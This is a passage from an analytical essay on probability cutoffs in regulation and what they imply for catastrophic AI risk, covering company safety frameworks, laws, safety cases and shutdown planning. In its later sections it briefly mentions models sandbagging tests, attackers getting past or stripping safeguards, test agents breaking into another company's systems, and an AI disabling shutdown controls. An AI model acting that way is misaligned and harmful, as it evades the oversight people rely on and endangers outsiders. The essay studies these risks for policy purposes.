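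| Screening of accidents near reactors | 1 in 10 million a year (dose just above the specified level) | 1 in 10 million a year (any larger dose) | None |
| European insurers' capital | 1 in 200 a year (loss just above the capital) | 1 in 200 a year (any larger loss) | None |

Designers must or should meet the aviation and dam figures, but these figures also determine when a designer can stop worrying about a failure. Both fall as the harm grows, and the dam figure falls exactly in proportion. This is strong evidence against a fixed cutoff in those fields.

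The cancer decisions fall between the two predictions. Officials used a lower cutoff for exposures that reached the whole country, but not nearly as low as expected value requires.

The fixed cutoffs for reactors and insurers look more like discounting tiny probabilities. However, American nuclear regulators also set a stricter target for large early releases than for core damage, so they do not treat all accidents beyond the dose level alike. When the Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall for banks' trading, it treated it as a defect that a fixed cutoff did not account for the size of rare losses. That is hard to explain if the committee had been following a principle that makes it rational to ignore their size.

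### Other reasons for ignoring a small probability

Many cutoffs exist because examining every risk would take too much attention. If that is the real reason, officials should still act on a tiny risk they already know about when the remedy is cheap. British inspectors did this when they enforced gas safety checks on landlords, despite an average risk of only 1 in 1.5 million a year. Someone who ignores all risks below a threshold higher than that would see no benefit in the checks, however little they cost. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue more generally that someone who completely ignores a risk has no reason to adopt even a free precaution against it.

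Most regulatory cutoffs also apply to bounded harms. At the usual US value of a statistical life, about $11.7 million, a one-in-a-million risk of one person's death is worth about $11.70, so ignoring it loses little for each person exposed. Officials who accept that loss would not necessarily ignore the same probability of a nation's destruction.

Another explanation is that officials do not know the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to give a very improbable outcome a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The argument does not apply to a lottery, whose odds are known exactly. Institutions also do not always ignore a risk when they do not know its probability. When space agencies could not estimate the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars, they limited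 the number of spores on a lander. Doubt about a very small calculated probability can also be a reason to raise it, as Ord and his colleagues argued about particle colliders.

Agencies may also think their estimates are probably too high, as EPA does with its cancer figures. An official who dismisses a calculated risk of one in a million may therefore believe the real risk is far lower, so the decision is weak evidence of how the same official would treat a known risk of one in a million.

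A true case of discounting would be one in which officials knew the probability of a grave harm, could have prevented it cheaply, and declined only because the probability was small. The FDA's approval of two carcinogenic dyes in 1986 comes fairly close. Ignoring the risk saved the agency no effort, and companies could have used other dyes. But the harm was bounded, the agency believed it had overstated the risk, and a court later rejected the de minimis exemption.

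### Practical reason in German law

Germany's Kalkar doctrine is the most promising example, because it concerns grave harms and is not a disguised cost-benefit test. Once the required precautions have been taken, the law in effect gives no weight to the remaining probability of an accident.

Yet the German threshold varies, since the state must act at a lower probability when the possible harm is greater. The court also based the doctrine on the limits of human knowledge and gave no probability below which a risk counts as zero. If an engineer identified a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown and a practicable way to remove it, the doctrine might well require the company to do so, whereas someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would leave the plant as it was.

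A sliding threshold cannot by itself stop someone from exploiting tiny probabilities. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to repay it with a thousand quadrillion days of happiness. If the victim doubts him, he can promise more. If the threshold falls in proportion to the stakes, and the victim's doubts grow more slowly than the promises, the probability of a large enough promise being kept will always exceed the threshold.

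The Constitutional Court avoided this problem in the collider case by requiring a coherent account of how the harm could happen before it would consider the size of the harm. The stranger has no such account. This requirement is closer to Martin Smith's idea of abnormality than to a probability cutoff. It excludes claims made without a reason, but it does not allow anyone to dismiss a well-understood danger merely because its probability is small.

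### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Regulatory practice therefore gives little support to probability discounting. But this does not mean that a donor should choose Charity Z. Regulators handle thousands of hazards, each affecting many people, and over many independent cases the average result is very likely to be close to the expected value. An agency that ignored a one-in-a-million risk to every American would therefore be making a mistake, and the resulting harm could in principle be counted.

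The appeal to long-run averages does not support choosing Charity Z. If a billion people each chose a separate charity like it every second for a million years, the chance that any of those charities saved anybody would be only about 1 in 3,000. Kosonen points out that the appeal can even count against maximising expected value in cases like this, since refusing the gamble is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. The success of expected value in ordinary regulation is therefore weak evidence for following it at probabilities like 1 in 10^26.

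Those who reject fanaticism must find other grounds, and each has a drawback. The devil's offers lead to near-certain death if two principles hold. The first is that a large enough prize can always make up for a tiny loss of probability. The second is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who refuses the last offer but prefers each offer to the one before has to deny the second principle. Someone who keeps the second principle has to deny the first, and so refuse some trade that looks favourable.

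One can deny the first principle by holding that utility has an upper bound, so that beyond some point more good adds almost nothing. This view is consistent with standard expected utility theory, and a person who follows it avoids the sure losses that discounters face. But it implies that, for some very large number of lives, saving that number for certain is better than a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving any larger number. If the bound is extremely high, the theory can still recommend choices that seem fanatical.

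Someone who accepts discounting must still decide which probability to compare with the threshold. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed this century, and one donor has a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing it. Under Buffon's threshold, the donor should take the danger seriously but ignore their own chance of averting it. If a million donors together have a chance above the threshold, however, that combined chance should not be ignored. Kosonen argues that discounting does not defeat longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in our most important decisions, although it might change which dangers longtermists should focus on.

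## What the practice implies for catastrophic AI risk

Leaders of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry have given probabilities of catastrophe far higher than those that some philosophers would ignore. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth's interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would do catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent. Elon Musk put it at 20 per cent and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 per cent. Yet AI companies' published safety policies do not state what probability of catastrophe the companies would tolerate.

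### Capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), the companies could base these thresholds on estimates of risk, on what a model can do, or on other factors. Most chose what a model can do. They test a new model, for example on whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards or stop work if it reaches a threshold. A model would reach one of OpenAI's thresholds if, for several months, it improved AI five times as fast as researchers did in 2024.

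Capability is only one part of risk. Suppose that ten groups a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model's help then gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The annual probability of an attack is about

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If the company released the model in a form that let anyone remove the safeguards, the probability would rise to about 1 in 100, although the model would be no more capable.

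Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that capability thresholds often leave out such outside factors, which makes it hard to judge how strong safeguards should be. They also found that companies usually accept or reject each kind of risk separately and rarely explain how they would judge the total. Screening a reactor's hazards one at a time creates the same problem.

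*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 per cent and xAI 13 per cent, and almost all the others scored below 10 per cent.

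Some companies specify a level of harm. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither policy gives the probability of such harm at which the company would have to stop.

The scores involve a good deal of judgment. The researchers work for SaferAI, whose staff also wrote the proposal behind the criteria and helped one of the companies, G42, with its policy. They scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. Anthropic has replaced its policy since the assessment. Companies earn credit for defining a tolerance, however lax, so one that openly accepted a 1 in 10 annual chance of killing 1,000 people could outscore one that gave no figure.

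### What the law requires

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based at least partly on the model's capabilities. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests miss some of its abilities or users get around the safeguards. But the code sets no maximum probability, and companies may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number.

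California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that set the number of victims at 100, and later amendments brought the bill closer to California's law. The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he and his co-authors defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack by 50 victims or $1 billion because some of these laws use those figures.

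Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses 50 deaths in its criterion for industrial sites, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law sets no frequency. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, so a company that promises little in its policy has few commitments it can be fined for breaking.

### Russell's tolerable chance of extinction

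Russell told Whitworth that if people accept a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

His starting point is stricter than official practice. The American target for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than his. Tightening that target by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give a tolerable chance of extinction of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. But that factor is small given how much worse the death of everyone is than a meltdown. The American guideline for federal dams allows 0.001 expected deaths a year. Applied to an event that would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, it would allow a probability of about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

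If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens, so regulators' limits on individual risk apply directly to that probability. The table gives the expected deaths at several annual probabilities.

| Annual probability of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | British limit for a member of the public | 820,000 |
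| 1 in a million | Lower boundary of the British tolerable band | 8,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | Upper end of Russell's range | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | Lower end of Russell's range | 8 |
| 1 in 8.2 trillion | American guideline for federal dams | 0.001 |

Chauncey Starr, the pioneer of risk analysis, suggested limits for nuclear power that also fit into this table. Khlaaf and West report that he recommended an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person's risk of death and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Starr also thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and leave others to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that the AI industry now both estimates the risks and decides which to accept.

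Even without counting future generations, 8,200 expected deaths a year is far too many to dismiss. A one-in-a-million cutoff that seems reasonable for people living near a waste site is therefore much harder to defend for catastrophic AI risk.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. Reactor engineers had a similar problem before the first serious accidents, and they dealt with it by breaking an accident into smaller events. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the chances that individual parts and safety systems would fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method works poorly for AI because it assumes that engineers can identify the possible failures in advance. People use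 an advanced AI model for many purposes in settings its developers do not control, and the developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer.

People also deliberately try to defeat AI safeguards, whereas a valve fails by accident. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and real attackers improve their chances by learning from failed attempts. The developer can reduce this risk by detecting and blocking suspicious users, but only if it controls access to the model.

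A model can also change after its assessment. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that the website Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models with their safeguards removed. Nobody can recall copies of a model from private computers, whereas a regulator can order a faulty reactor to shut down.

Engineers can learn from an accident at one reactor before the next accident happens. But millions of copies of an AI model share the same flaws, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Engineers could still learn from smaller accidents if companies report them and the worst failures resemble the milder ones.

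For all these reasons, risk estimates can differ enormously. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad range and provide no clear line. If estimates of a model's annual risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion, the range includes most of the limits in the table, and a regulator cannot tell whether the model meets them.

These differences mainly affect the methods for showing that a system meets a limit. They do not justify tolerating a higher probability of killing everyone, and the difficulty of learning from mistakes is, if anything, a reason to tolerate a lower one.

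### Disagreement about the probabilities

A de minimis cutoff does little to settle the dispute over AI, because the probabilities that worried people give are far above any cutoff in use. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 950 a year, roughly ten times the British limit. Spread over a decade, it is about 1 in 95 a year. An estimate for the whole century would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to fall under the British boundary of one in a million a year. Probability discounting would not remove a 10 per cent risk either, because 10 per cent is a thousand times the threshold Buffon proposed.

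The parties therefore disagree about other things, such as whether a company can reduce the danger by stopping. Russell described a conversation with the head of an AI company who thought that any firm that stopped would simply lose its place, and that only governments could end the race. Others expect benefits large enough to justify some risk. Sceptics think the stated probabilities are wrong or not based on a sound method.

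An essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that claims about extinction rest on poorly examined assumptions. Its two writers have spent much of their careers disputing forecasts of environmental catastrophe. They point to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but thought an AI might cause it by secretly producing vast quantities of greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI with that much hidden industry could not build more warheads. They accept that people could use AI to do catastrophic harm, and want more attention paid to that danger.

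They also see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its makers' intentions, in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They write that the alarming incidents involved models in training or tests, and they compare these models to an aircraft prototype that a test pilot pushes to its limits. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because a test can harm outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Such a test is evidence about how well the developer can contain its models, even if it reveals little about the product that customers use.

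In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argued that we can infer little about an outcome's probability from its severity. The essay takes as its model a 1942 calculation by physicists on the American atomic bomb project, who wondered whether an explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. They worked out that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction released it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

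The essay is right about severity, and the German court made much the same point about the Large Hadron Collider. But the physicists did their calculation before the test, and the people who wanted to build the bomb did the checking. They also had well-understood physics, though their calculation could still have contained a mistake. AI developers have no comparable theory for ruling out a disaster.

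When the evidence is poor, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. An American reactor company must show that its design is safe before it can operate, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had to show that benzene was dangerous before it could tighten the exposure limit. Asking for extraordinary evidence that AI is dangerous in effect puts the burden on those who want to regulate it, as in the benzene case, while asking for proof that it is safe puts the burden on the developer, as with reactors.

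A person unsure which side to believe could average the estimates. If they give a 10 per cent chance to the view that the risk this century is 10 per cent, and otherwise believe it is practically zero, their overall estimate is 1 per cent for the century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is still at the British limit. For their estimate to fall to one in a million a year, they would have to give the 10 per cent figure only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Sceptics can fairly answer that nobody should give weight to a number merely because someone famous said it. The average is useful only if there is a believable account of how the catastrophe would happen, and sceptics dispute that there is one.

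### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The version of Anthropic's policy that they scored allowed the company to consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. Anthropic's stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

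A company can sensibly ask how much harm it would prevent by withholding a model. If anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for a cyberattack, withholding a similar one may prevent very little.

Each release can change the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model is 20 per cent riskier than the last, and every company considers that a small increase. After ten releases, the risk is about six times what it was (1.2^10), although nobody approved a large increase. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. They also found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

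If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference because the other four models will appear anyway, even though the five releases together create the whole risk. A European rule for transport systems prevents small increases in risk from adding up by requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. For AI, a regulator could fix the baseline for measuring marginal risk at a particular date and require companies to report total risk as well.

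### Limits and safety cases for AI

The British duty to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit would be especially useful for AI, because any limit on the probability of catastrophe would be partly a guess. A safeguard that halved a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an attack killing 10,000 people would prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year, worth about $5.9 million at $11.7 million a life. With a disproportion factor of 10, the highest figure suggested at the Sizewell inquiry, a company would have to spend up to $59 million a year on the safeguard.

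If the estimated probability were ten times too high, the company would be spending ten times too much, so people would again dispute the probabilities when a measure was expensive. Decisions about cheap measures would be easier to settle. For example, a safeguard that cost $100,000 a year would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the estimate were fifty times too high.

Regulators could set limits on quantities that testers can measure, as space agencies did with spores on Mars landers. One candidate is the success rate of attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues suggest a limit of less than 1 per cent as an example, and found no company that had set one. Such a limit would need a standard set of attacks, independent testers, and some evidence connecting the success rate to harm. Regulators would also need to revise it regularly as attackers improved.

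The developer could instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For AI, the argument usually takes one of three forms: the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first is the simplest to test, but it fails if the model deliberately performs badly in tests or gains new abilities from tools added later.

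A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough" and a reviewer who can reject it. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers have borrowed the term from safety engineering and weakened its meaning. British nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator that can stop them from operating. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had even promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

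### Preparing for events outside the assessment

The companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes, and that they rely too much on past events when they try. It proposes inventing scenarios systematically and estimating how likely and costly each would be.

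Better lists would help, but they will always be incomplete. American nuclear plants also keep portable pumps, which are useful in many kinds of emergency. Equivalent measures for AI would include a rehearsed way to shut a model down quickly, and backup arrangements that let hospitals and power networks keep running without their usual computer systems.

These measures would need regular drills and someone with clear authority to order a shutdown. They would also have to keep working during the emergency. An AI system that had broken into a company's network, for example, might disable the shutdown controls there. There may be no such controls for a model already on thousands of private computers, so the developer would have to consider this before releasing it.

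### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate what they would have to pay for disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest losses from terrorism with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack for the insurers to assess. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud-computing provider. In an earlier exercise, an imaginary attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

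*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI similar to the Treasury's terrorism exercise for insurers. The Treasury requires all but the smallest insurers to take part, and at least 90 per cent respond. The programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. The Treasury's authority over insurers brings in far more participants than a private exercise would attract. Lloyd's of London, which runs its own disaster scenarios, had 57 participating firms in 2023, while the Treasury's exercise had an estimated 700 or more in 2017.

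The authors admit that AI catastrophes could be much larger than terrorist attacks and could trigger one another. They answer that many of the losses would be familiar, since a cyberattack closes the same businesses whether or not the attacker used AI. They also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears. This is doubtful, because the Treasury tells insurers to assume the attack has happened. An insurer can find that the attack would cost $50 billion without learning whether its annual probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

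The exercise would therefore estimate losses but not their probability, which someone else would have to estimate. It would also need information from AI companies about how their models could fail, and people to estimate the deaths and other losses that insurance does not cover. It could be useful for a disaster that costs billions of dollars and leaves most of society intact. It could not put a price on extinction, because no insurers or claimants would remain.
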